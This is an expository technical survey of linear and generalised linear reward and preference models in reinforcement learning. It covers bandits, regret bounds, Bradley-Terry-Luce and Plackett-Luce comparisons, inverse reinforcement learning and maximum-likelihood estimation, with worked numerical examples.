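# Learning with linear and generalised linear reward and preference models in reinforcement learning

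## What a reward model is and what it means to learn one

In reinforcement learning, a system improves its choices by trial and error, using a number called the reward that measures how good each outcome was. A reward model is a function, fitted to data, that predicts the reward when nobody can write down a formula for it. A linear reward model describes each possible action by a list of numbers, called its features, and predicts the reward as a weighted sum of those features. A generalised linear model passes the sum through a fixed curve, which turns it into the probability of a click, a thumbs-up or a preference. Both kinds are simple enough that theorists can prove how much data a system needs to learn one, and how much reward it loses while gathering that data.

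### Policies, bandits and Markov decision processes

In 2010 the most prominent panel on Yahoo!'s front page highlighted one news article at a time, from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) treats the choice of article as a learning problem, and a companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), describes it as a contextual bandit problem. The context is what the site knows about the visitor, such as age and gender, and the action is the article. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected reward is its click-through rate.

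Problems of this form are called contextual bandits, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a protocol of T rounds. In each round the learner (the algorithm that makes the choices) observes a context x, chooses an action a, and receives a reward for that action alone. It does not observe how the visitor would have responded to a different article. A policy is a rule that assigns to each context an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, and the learner tries to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

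Because the learner sees only the outcomes of its own choices, it cannot just pick whatever has worked best so far. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a learner tries each action once and then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, it gets 0 from the better action, never tries that action again, and receives 0.25 less per round on average than it could have. To avoid this, the learner must explore, which means sometimes choosing an action whose average reward is low but based on few trials.

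A language model answering a prompt can be described in the same way. The prompt is the context, the whole answer is the action, and the model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners usually give one reward to the complete answer and treat its tokens as parts of a single action.

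In a bandit, the learner's action does not affect the next context. In a Markov decision process, the action can affect the next state. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action. The learner acts for H steps, called the horizon, and then starts again. Each run is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. For example, if the news site plans a reading session of ten stories, and the early stories change what the visitor wants to read later, then H is 10 and the record of the session is a trajectory. A conversation over several turns has the same structure. When H = 1, the Markov decision process is a contextual bandit.

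### Why the reward has to be inferred

For some tasks, an engineer can write the reward as a formula. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns 1 when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. No such formula exists for how helpful or tactful an answer is, but people can usually recognise these qualities in a particular case, so developers collect their judgements and infer the reward from them.

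The judgements come in several forms. A rating scores one answer on a scale, say from 1 to 5. A binary label is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a click. A comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt a person prefers. Developers of language models mostly train on comparisons, according to Lambert. When labellers also indicate how strong their preference is, developers often discard the strength and keep only which answer won.

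Comparisons are popular partly because they are easy for labellers to make. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that offices change hands and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The label does not record how strongly the user preferred it, or whether the name or the caveat decided the choice. A preferred answer may also be wrong, only less so than the alternative.

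The reward is hidden, and each label is noisy evidence about it. To infer the reward from the labels, the learner needs a model of how people produce them. For comparisons, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which people are more likely to prefer the higher-reward answer when the gap in reward is larger.

The best-known use of learned rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps. Lambert illustrates them with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that established the recipe:

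1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, so that it responds to questions and does not merely continue the text.
2. People compare answers that the model has generated (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step), and the developers train a reward model to predict the preferences.
3. The language model answers a further set of prompts, 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

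In the third step, a penalty normally keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy for human preferences and optimising hard against it exploits its errors. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training than this, and much of the newer work uses tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For tasks without such a check, the reward still comes from human preferences.

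### Regret, suboptimality and sample complexity

A reward model that overestimates every reward by the same amount leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but even a small error can do great harm if it gives a bad action the highest predicted reward. Theorists therefore usually judge learning by the policy it produces, and they do so in two ways.

Regret is the total value that the learner loses over T rounds by not having acted optimally from the start. With r(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in context x, and π* for the best policy,

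Regret(T) = Σₜ [ r(xₜ, π*(xₜ)) − r(xₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Suppose a certain kind of visitor clicks on article A 5% of the time and on article B 3% of the time. Each time the site shows B instead of A, it loses 0.02 expected clicks. If it shows B in 1,000 of 10,000 such visits, its regret is 20 clicks. The definition uses expected rewards, so a lucky run of clicks on B does not reduce regret. In a Markov decision process, the sum runs over episodes, and each term is the gap in expected total reward.

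Suboptimality is the gap in expected value between the best policy and the one the learner returns. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) defines it as an average over prompts. If a language model gives the best answer to half of all prompts, and on the other half gives an answer worth 0.7 when the best is worth 0.9, its suboptimality is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

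A learner can have high regret and still return a policy with no suboptimality. A site that tossed a coin between A and B for all 10,000 visits would have a regret of 100 clicks, five times as much as in the earlier example. Yet by the end its data would almost certainly show that A is better, so it could return the optimal policy. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) accordingly treats keeping regret low and identifying the best action as distinct objectives. Regret is the natural measure for a news site, because every lost click involves a real visitor. A company that trains a language model on a fixed file of comparisons has no rounds over which to add up regret, and it cares about the final policy.

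If the contexts come from one fixed distribution, low regret guarantees a policy that is good in expectation. A learner with regret R over T rounds can pick uniformly at random from the policies it used in those rounds, and the expected suboptimality of the chosen policy is R/T.

Sample complexity is the number of labels, or episodes, the learner needs to bring the error below a chosen level. Zhu and colleagues prove that if n comparisons cover the relevant actions well enough and the learner chooses its policy cautiously, the policy's suboptimality is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where d is the number of features and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 13. The formula then gives n = 13/0.1², or 1,300 comparisons, for a suboptimality of 0.1, and 5,200 for 0.05. Halving the error takes four times the data, which is typical of estimates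 from noisy labels.

### How to read a bound

Many results for linear rewards bound regret by a quantity of order d√T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d = 10 and T = 10,000 give a bound of 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per round. With four times as many rounds, the total doubles to 2,000 and the average falls to 0.05. Doubling the number of features doubles the bound. When regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, which is a minimum requirement for a learning algorithm.

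O(d√T) means "at most a constant times d√T". Ω(d√T) means "at least a constant times d√T", and theorists use it for lower bounds, which are limits that no algorithm can beat on every problem in a given class. Θ(d√T) means that both hold. A tilde, as in Õ(d√T), means that the author has also dropped logarithmic factors.

What the tilde hides can be substantial. LinUCB, the algorithm tested on the Yahoo! panel, keeps a range of plausible rewards for each action and chooses the action whose range reaches highest. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, with probability 1 − δ, its regret is at most a constant times

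√( dT · log(1 + T/d) · [ d log(1 + T) + log(1/δ) + 1 ] ),

which is Õ(d√T). For d = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this comes to about 8,150, eight times the headline figure of 1,000. The constants matter even more. With those from the proof the guarantee is about 540,000, although rewards in this theorem lie between −1 and 1, so that no learner could lose more than 20,000 in 10,000 rounds. The guarantee first drops below that trivial limit after nearly 30 million rounds.

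Such bounds are loose because the proof covers the worst case and favours simplicity over sharp constants, not because the algorithm is defective. They are therefore a poor guide to how many clicks a given site will lose, but they are good for comparing how the loss grows with the number of rounds, features or actions. A "constant" may also depend on the problem. When feedback is yes or no, it can include a measure of how close to certain the answers are, which is sometimes very large.

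### Why structure is needed

If the reward of one action gives no information about the reward of any other, the learner must try every action separately. Foster and Rakhlin show that with A such actions and a single context, the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(AT). For 20 articles and 10,000 visits, √(AT) is about 450, which is tolerable.

If the site distinguishes 1,000 kinds of visitor and learns about each from scratch, the bound becomes √(AKT), where K is the number of contexts (here, kinds of visitor). That is about 14,000, more than the 10,000 clicks at stake. The bound is this large because there are 20,000 pairings of visitor kind and article but only 10,000 visits, so at least half of the pairings never occur.

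Language models are far beyond this point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, and many prompts appear only once. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock", a Markov decision process with two actions at each step and a reward only if the learner chooses correctly at all H steps. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴴ, which for H = 20 is about once in a million episodes.

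Linear models escape by assuming that actions share features. A known function φ, the feature map, turns each action in its context into a vector of d numbers. For an article these might encode its topic, its length and how well it matches the visitor's interests; for a language model's answer they usually come from inside the network. The expected reward is then the inner product

r(x, a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩ = θ*₁φ₁(x, a) + … + θ*_d φ_d(x, a),

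where the parameter θ* is a vector of d weights that the learner does not know. The assumption that the true reward really has this form, which theorists call realisability, is a strong one. If it holds, the gain is large: the number of actions and the number of contexts both vanish from the LinUCB bound, and d takes their place.

Suppose that d is 10 and that someone reports the exact rewards of ten actions whose feature vectors are linearly independent. These rewards give ten linear equations in ten unknowns, and the only solution is θ*. The learner can then calculate the reward of every other action in every context, including actions that nobody has tried. If the labels are noisy, the learner needs more than ten, but every label still gives information about θ* because the same ten weights determine the rewards of all actions.

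## How the linear and generalised linear models are written

A label can be a star rating, a click, a count, a choice between two answers or a recorded journey. Each model assumes a linear score, z = ⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩, and the models differ in how the label depends on that score.

### Ratings, clicks and counts

The simplest model is for numeric rewards. The learner sees the features and the number

y = ⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩ + ε,

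where ε is noise that averages zero whatever the context and action. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) calls a bandit with such rewards a linear bandit. If θ* = (2, 1), an action with features (1, 0) has a score of 2, and its ratings scatter around 2.

This does not work for clicks. The expected value of a click is a probability, which has to lie between 0 and 1, and an action with features (1, 1) would have a score of 3. A generalised linear model keeps the mean in range with its fixed curve, an increasing function μ:

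E[y | x, a] = μ(⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩).

*Parametric Bandits* (Filippi, Cappé and colleagues, 2010) brought this model from statistics to bandits. Most bandit papers call μ the link function. Statisticians usually use that name for the inverse of μ, which maps the mean to the score, so *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) calls μ the inverse link.

The formula above fixes only the average label. For the full distribution, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Bandits*, use the canonical exponential family, in which the probability (or density) of a label y at score z is

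p(y | z) = exp( (y·z − m(z))/g + h(y) ).

Here g is a positive constant that sets the noise level, h(y) is a weight that does not depend on the score, and m(z) is whatever function makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mean follows from m. Since the probabilities add up to 1 at every score, the derivative of their sum with respect to z is 0. That derivative is the average of (y − m′(z))/g, so the average of y must be m′(z), and μ = m′. Differentiating once more gives the variance, g·μ′(z). Three choices of m cover most of the feedback that theorists study:

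| Feedback | m(z) | μ(z) | Variance | Mean at a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian: a numeric rating | z²/2 | z | g | 1 |
| Bernoulli: yes or no | log(1 + eᶻ) | σ(z) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0.73 |
| Poisson: a count | eᶻ | eᶻ | eᶻ | 2.72 |

The Gaussian row is the linear model. In the Bernoulli row, where g = 1, the variance of the label equals the slope of the curve. Both are 0.25 at a score of 0 and 0.0066 at a score of 5. At a score of 5, nearly every label is a yes, and a small change in the score barely changes how often a no appears. This flattening of the curve is called saturation.

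Because μ is increasing, the action with the highest score also has the highest expected reward, so the learner only has to rank scores, as *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2017) notes. The loss from a wrong choice still depends on the shape of μ. Picking an action with a score of 1 when 2 was available loses 0.15 clicks on average, while picking 5 when 6 was available loses 0.004.

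### Comparisons and rankings

Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a ≻ b | x) = exp r(x, a) / ( exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b) ).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp r(x, a) turns the right-hand side into 1/(1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)])), which is σ of the gap between the scores. With a linear reward, the gap is itself an inner product:

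P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(⟨θ*, ψ⟩), with ψ = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b).

This is the Bernoulli model with the feature difference ψ in place of φ. Fitting a reward model to comparisons is therefore logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun put it. The regression needs no intercept because swapping the two answers reverses the sign of ψ and changes the probability from p to 1 − p.

If θ* is again (2, 1), two answers with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores 2 and 1. The feature difference ψ is (1, −1) and the score gap is 1, so the first answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Each further unit of gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so a gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

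If the labeller ranks K answers, the Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(a₁ ≻ a₂ ≻ … ≻ a_K | x) = ∏ₖ exp r(x, aₖ) / ( exp r(x, aₖ) + … + exp r(x, a_K) ).

With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Suppose a third answer has features (1, 1) and so a score of 3. It comes first with probability e³/(e³ + e² + e), or 0.67. The answer with score 2 then beats the answer with score 1 with probability 0.73, as before, so the whole ranking has probability 0.49. The 0.73 is unchanged because the model makes a substantive assumption, Luce's choice axiom, that the odds between two answers do not depend on the other answers available. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small K because people can hold only a few items in mind, and they cite advice to ask for rankings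 of no more than seven items.

### Whole trajectories

For a Markov decision process, the options that a person compares may be whole trajectories. The easiest way to score a trajectory τ is to add up the features of its steps,

φ(τ) = φ(s₁, a₁) + … + φ(s_H, a_H),

and take the inner product with θ*. The score is then the total reward, and the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another is σ of the gap in total reward. Gaps can grow with the horizon. If one reading session is better than another by 0.5 at each of its ten steps, the total gap is 5, and the comparison is almost certain to go its way.

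In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) allow φ(τ) to be any known vector that describes the trajectory as a whole. For example, a feature might record whether a session ever showed the same story twice. A sum over steps cannot express this unless the state already lists the stories shown. With such a feature, the reward is no longer Markovian, because how good the next story is depends on the session so far, and the best policy may have to depend on the full history. The number of such policies grows faster than exponentially with the horizon, which is the main technical difficulty in the proofs. The same φ(τ) can be used when a person gives a single trajectory one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with the probability of a thumbs-up equal to σ(⟨θ*, φ(τ)⟩).

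A labeller may also compare two actions in the same state by what they eventually lead to. Zhu and colleagues model this by assuming that the optimal Q-function is linear in known features. This function gives the expected total reward of taking an action and acting optimally afterwards. The comparison formula stays the same, but θ* describes long-run values rather than the reward of a single step.

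### Where the curves come from

The logistic curve can be justified behaviourally by the random utility model, which *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) traces to Thurstone in 1927. In this model, each option's utility is its score plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the higher utility. The distribution of the noise determines the shape of the curve.

Suppose the noise terms ξⱼ are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, for which P(ξ ≤ t) = exp(−e⁻ᵗ). *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives a short proof that this assumption leads to the Plackett-Luce model. If option j has utility uⱼ = rⱼ + ξⱼ, then exp(−uⱼ) has an exponential distribution with rate exp(rⱼ), like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off exp(rⱼ) times an hour on average. The option with the highest utility has the shortest wait, and the probability that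 option j's alarm goes off first is its share of the total rate, exp(rⱼ)/Σₖ exp(rₖ). For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Equivalently, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains, the difference between two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution.

Normal noise with standard deviation s leads instead to the probit model, P(a ≻ b | x) = Φ([r(x, a) − r(x, b)]/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If s is chosen so that the noise in a comparison has the same standard deviation as in the logistic model, a reward gap of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.71, compared with 0.73 under the logistic model. The models differ much more at large gaps. At a gap of 10, the weaker option wins about once in 22,000 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in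 57 million under the probit.

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes the logistic and probit models as often the most accurate and the easiest to use when the options are close in utility. It also lists less common links, including the Cauchy, the Weibull and the complementary log-log. The logistic model is better suited to rankings. According to *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), under normal noise there is no comparable formula for a choice among many options, and Luce's axiom fails. The probit model fits the general equation E[y] = μ(z), but it lies outside the canonical exponential family, where yes-or-no labels always follow the logistic curve.

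Researchers disagree about what the noise represents. It may be the part of a person's taste that others do not share, or slips and changes of mind by the same person. Economists often take it to be something the chooser knows and the observer does not. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out this reading, in which the person always picks the best option and only looks random to the observer. The formula is the same under every interpretation, but the interpretation matters for data collection, because asking one person the same question ten times averages out slips but not a lasting difference in taste.

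### What comparisons leave undetermined

A parameter is identifiable if no other parameter would produce the same distribution of labels. Comparisons do not identify the reward function, because adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to every reward multiplies each exponential in the Plackett-Luce formula by exp f(x), which cancels. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) uses this cancellation to prove that the original and shifted rewards imply the same preferences.

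For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The features differ by (0, 1), so the reward gap is θ*₂ and the first weight never enters the likelihood. The first action wins 73% of the time whether θ* is (2, 1) or (−50, 1). Comparisons between these two actions therefore cannot determine the first weight, however many are collected.

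Thumbs-up labels would identify both components of θ*. Under the Bernoulli model with θ* = (2, 1), the two actions score 3 and 2 and receive a thumbs-up with probabilities 0.95 and 0.88. Inverting σ recovers both scores. Their difference gives θ*₂ = 1, and subtracting this from the first score gives θ*₁ = 2.

The learner can choose between these two actions without knowing θ*₁, since θ*₂ alone decides which is better. But θ*₁ matters for judging whether either answer is good enough to show to a user, or whether one prompt received a better answer than another. A weight can also be uncertain when the actions do not share its feature. With features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only difference is (1, −1), so the data determine θ*₁ − θ*₂ but neither weight alone. In general, the data identify θ* only along the directions that the observed feature differences span. Other prompts can supply the missing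 directions if their answers differ in the relevant feature.

Zhu and colleagues make the weights unique by requiring them to sum to zero. This suits models in which every action has its own indicator feature, because adding a constant to every weight then changes no comparison. If the feature differences span all d dimensions, however, θ* is already identifiable, and the requirement excludes valid weight vectors such as (2, 1).

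Preferences also don't determine the scale of the reward. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise scale q(x) vary between prompts, so that the preference probability is σ(reward gap / q(x)). A gap of 1 with noise scale 1 and a gap of 2 with noise scale 2 both give 0.73, and multiplying the rewards and the noise scale for a prompt by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged. The standard model removes this ambiguity by setting the noise scale to 1 for every prompt. A reward gap of 1 then means that the higher-reward option wins 73% of comparisons, and a θ* with a large norm may reflect either strong preferences or just consistent labellers.

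### Demonstrations as choices

When the data are records of what people did rather than comparisons, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from them. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator who starts in state s₀ follows trajectory τ with probability

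P(τ) = exp⟨θ*, φ(τ)⟩ / Σ exp⟨θ*, φ(τ′)⟩,

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ′ possible from s₀, and φ(τ) adds up the features of the steps. Zhu and colleagues observe that, when transitions are deterministic, this is the first choice in a Plackett-Luce ranking: each demonstration is the winner of a contest with every route the person could have taken. If there are just two routes, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and θ* = (2, 1), the person takes the first with probability 0.73, exactly as in a comparison.

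The name comes from another derivation of the same formula, which finds the most random distribution over trajectories whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Maximum likelihood leads to the same condition. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that the gradient of the log-likelihood is the difference between the demonstrated features and those that the current weights predict. If demonstrators pass through more scenery than predicted, the weight on scenery goes up.

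For this method Zhu and colleagues prove what they describe as its first sample-complexity bound. With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( N²(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

N is the largest number of trajectories possible from any starting state, C is a constant, and λ is a small positive number that the analyst chooses. For an error v, the norm on the left is √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)v), where the matrix Σ averages the squared feature differences over pairs of possible trajectories. The norm gives more weight to errors in directions where trajectories differ a lot.

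Apart from the λ term, the error shrinks like 1/√n, but the other factors can be enormous. With two actions at each of ten steps, N is 1,024, so the factor N² multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about a million. The constant γ is exp(−4LB)/2, and in the proof L must bound the features summed over a whole trajectory. If each step has features of length up to 1, L can be 10, and with B = 1 the factor 1/γ² is above 10³⁵. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that N can be much larger than d, and suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons might help. They also analyse a version where the demonstrator chooses one action at a time, with probabilities given by a linear Q-function. In that version the number of actions replaces N, so 2 replaces 1,024 in the example.

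In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove an error bound that no longer depends on N. When transitions are deterministic, the model is correct and n is large enough, the squared error is of order d/n. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.01, up to constants and the confidence level. They measure error with the covariance of the features under the demonstrator's own behaviour, so routes people rarely take have little effect on it. Converting the result to the norm of Zhu and colleagues multiplies the bound on the squared error by 1/γ but does not reintroduce N. A lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the order d/n in this setting.

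When transitions are random, maximum likelihood leads to a non-convex optimisation problem, which may be intractable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse a related convex method whose error still falls in proportion to 1/n, but with a factor that can exceed d. They leave open whether any tractable method is also statistically optimal.

Demonstrations also leave parts of the reward undetermined. If every possible session contains exactly ten stories, no demonstration can show what a story is worth in itself. Rawat and Rust describe a subtler case called reward shaping, which takes a function of the state and adds to each step's reward the function's expected discounted value at the next state minus its value at the current state. This does not change behaviour, so the original and shaped rewards cannot be distinguished from the data. But the two rewards can lead to different behaviour if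 the transition probabilities later change, so a reward that explains the demonstrations perfectly may give wrong predictions in a new environment.

### Assumptions that the guarantees share

Four assumptions recur in the theory, whatever the form of the feedback:

- The learner knows the feature map φ, and it stays fixed. In a language model, φ(x, a) is typically the network's final hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, by the count of Liu, Shi and Sun. Developers usually go on training the whole network with the reward model, as they did for InstructGPT, so φ moves during learning and the assumption holds only approximately.
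- The learner knows the link μ. For comparisons this includes the premise that preferences depend only on a gap between scores, which rules out people who prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.
- The parameter has length at most B, and the features have length at most 1. Scores then lie between −B and B, and the slope of the link cannot fall to zero. The worst-case curvature constant κ is one divided by the smallest possible slope. For logistic ratings it equals 2 + e^B + e^(−B), which is 5 for B = 1 and 150 for B = 5. A feature difference can have length 2, so for comparisons with B = 5, κ rises to about 22,000.
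- The true reward is realisable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can do without this assumption: if no linear reward explains the demonstrations, their estimate still approaches the best linear approximation at a rate of 1/n. Many other guarantees have no such fallback.

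## Estimating the parameter from ratings and comparisons

If the feature map and the link are known, the learner only has to estimate the weights θ*. This is tractable because the usual loss is convex in the weights, so any local minimum is global.

### Ridge regression

For numeric ratings, the learner can choose the θ that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨θ, φᵢ⟩)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where φᵢ is the feature vector of the i-th rated action and λ is a small positive number that penalises long parameters. Statisticians call this ridge regression. Setting the gradient to zero gives a system of d linear equations, whose solution is

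θ̂ = V⁻¹b, with V = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ and b = Σᵢ yᵢφᵢ.

The penalty makes V invertible even if the data miss some directions. V and b are running sums, so the learner can update them with each new rating and then discard the rating.

Suppose people rate an action with features (1, 0) a hundred times, giving an average rating of 2.1, and an action with features (0, 1) four times, giving an average of 0.7. With λ = 1, V has 101 and 5 on its diagonal and b is (210, 2.8), so the estimate is (2.08, 0.56). The penalty shrinks the first weight by 1% and the second by 20%, because there is little data for the second.

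Substituting yᵢ = ⟨θ*, φᵢ⟩ + εᵢ into the solution shows where the error comes from:

θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹ Σᵢ εᵢφᵢ − λV⁻¹θ*.

The first term is noise and the second is the bias from the penalty. If the ratings have noise with variance g and the choice of actions did not depend on earlier ratings, the covariance matrix of the first term is at most gV⁻¹.

### The confidence ellipsoid

The matrix V also describes how far the truth may be from the estimate. The confidence ellipsoid is the set of all θ with

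‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β, where ‖v‖_V = √(vᵀVv),

and the radius β is large enough for the set to contain θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of V, and the half-length of each axis is β divided by the square root of the eigenvalue. Directions with much data have large eigenvalues, so the ellipsoid is narrow there.

If we ignore the penalty in the example and assume Gaussian noise with variance 1, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_V is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. Its mean is d, which is why β usually grows like √d. For d = 2, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so β = √5.99 ≈ 2.45 gives a 95% region. The region's half-length is 0.245 along the first axis, which has a hundred ratings, and 1.22 along the second, which has four.

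For any action with features φ, the scores consistent with the ellipsoid are

⟨θ̂, φ⟩ ± β‖φ‖_(V⁻¹).

This applies even to actions nobody has rated, and LinUCB uses it to get its range of plausible rewards. If the learner picks actions based on earlier ratings, the features depend on past noise, and β has to be somewhat larger.

### Maximum likelihood for clicks and comparisons

With clicks, counts or comparisons, the learner can instead choose the parameter that makes the observed labels most probable. Under the exponential family, the negative log-likelihood is, up to a term that does not involve θ,

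L(θ) = (1/g) Σᵢ [ m(⟨θ, φᵢ⟩) − yᵢ⟨θ, φᵢ⟩ ].

Because m′ = μ, its gradient and its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) are

∇L(θ) = (1/g) Σᵢ [ μ(⟨θ, φᵢ⟩) − yᵢ ] φᵢ,

∇²L(θ) = (1/g) Σᵢ μ′(⟨θ, φᵢ⟩) φᵢφᵢᵀ.

The gradient of L is the sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by its prediction error. The Hessian is the sum of the features' outer products, each multiplied by the link's slope μ′. For any vector v, vᵀ∇²L(θ)v equals (1/g) Σᵢ μ′(⟨θ, φᵢ⟩)⟨v, φᵢ⟩², which cannot be negative because μ is increasing, so L is convex. In the Gaussian case, the slope is 1 everywhere and minimising L is ordinary least squares. For comparisons, g = 1 and the feature difference ψ replaces φ.

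The estimate usually has no closed form because θ appears inside the nonlinear link function μ. Newton's method finds it through a series of least-squares fits, weighting each label by the slope of μ at the current estimate. Every refit goes through all the past labels, but one-pass estimators avoid this.

Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound for comparisons to smooth rewards that are not linear in θ, but the extended bound has a term proportional to the reward's curvature that does not vanish as the number of labels grows.

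The negative log-likelihood of the logistic model is convex but may have no minimum. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) explains that the maximum likelihood estimate exists only if no hyperplane separates the features of the yes labels from those of the no labels. Suppose that a hundred labels all compare the same two answers, whose scores differ by 5. The better answer wins every comparison with probability 0.51, in which case the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap goes to infinity. If the true gap is 2, the probability that the better answer wins every comparison is about three in a million.

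A stronger preference can make estimation worse. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) analyses this effect in terms of the length of θ*. According to *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026), logistic data with Gaussian features are separable with high probability when n is far above d but far below d times the length of θ*, and the maximum likelihood estimate is then not finite. A ridge penalty restores a finite estimate, as does Zhu and colleagues' restriction of the search to parameters of length at most B.

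### Saturation and Fisher information

The expected Hessian at the true parameter is the Fisher information, which measures how much the labels reveal about each direction of θ*. For comparisons it is

I(θ*) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ψᵢψᵢᵀ, with pᵢ = σ(⟨θ*, ψᵢ⟩).

In large samples the estimate is approximately normal, with mean θ* and covariance I(θ*)⁻¹. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that each comparison adds to I(θ*) the outer product of its feature difference with itself, multiplied by the variance of its outcome.

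Saturation reduces the information through the second factor. The table shows the information in one comparison with a feature difference of length 1, and the number of such comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 in the score gap.

| Score gap | Better answer wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
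| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |

A pair with a gap of 5 needs about 38 times as many labels as a tied pair to provide the same information. This changes the shape of the confidence ellipsoid. Suppose the learner has a hundred comparisons in each of two perpendicular directions, with a gap of 0 in one and 5 in the other. V is the same in both directions, so a region based on V is a circle, but the region based on the Fisher information is about six times as long in the direction with the gap of 5.

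When the gap is 5, a single label is correct about which answer is better 99.3% of the time, but learning that the gap is 5 and not 4.8 takes 15,000 labels. That precision matters if the learner will reuse the same weights to score other answers.

### An error bound for finite samples

The normal approximation holds only in the limit of many labels. For a finite number n of comparisons, Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

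‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ),

where Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ ψᵢψᵢᵀ, C is a universal constant and γ is a lower bound on the slope of the link. Apart from λ, the norm on the left is the root-mean-square error of the estimated score gaps over the pairs in the dataset. If Σ is invertible, λ can be 0.

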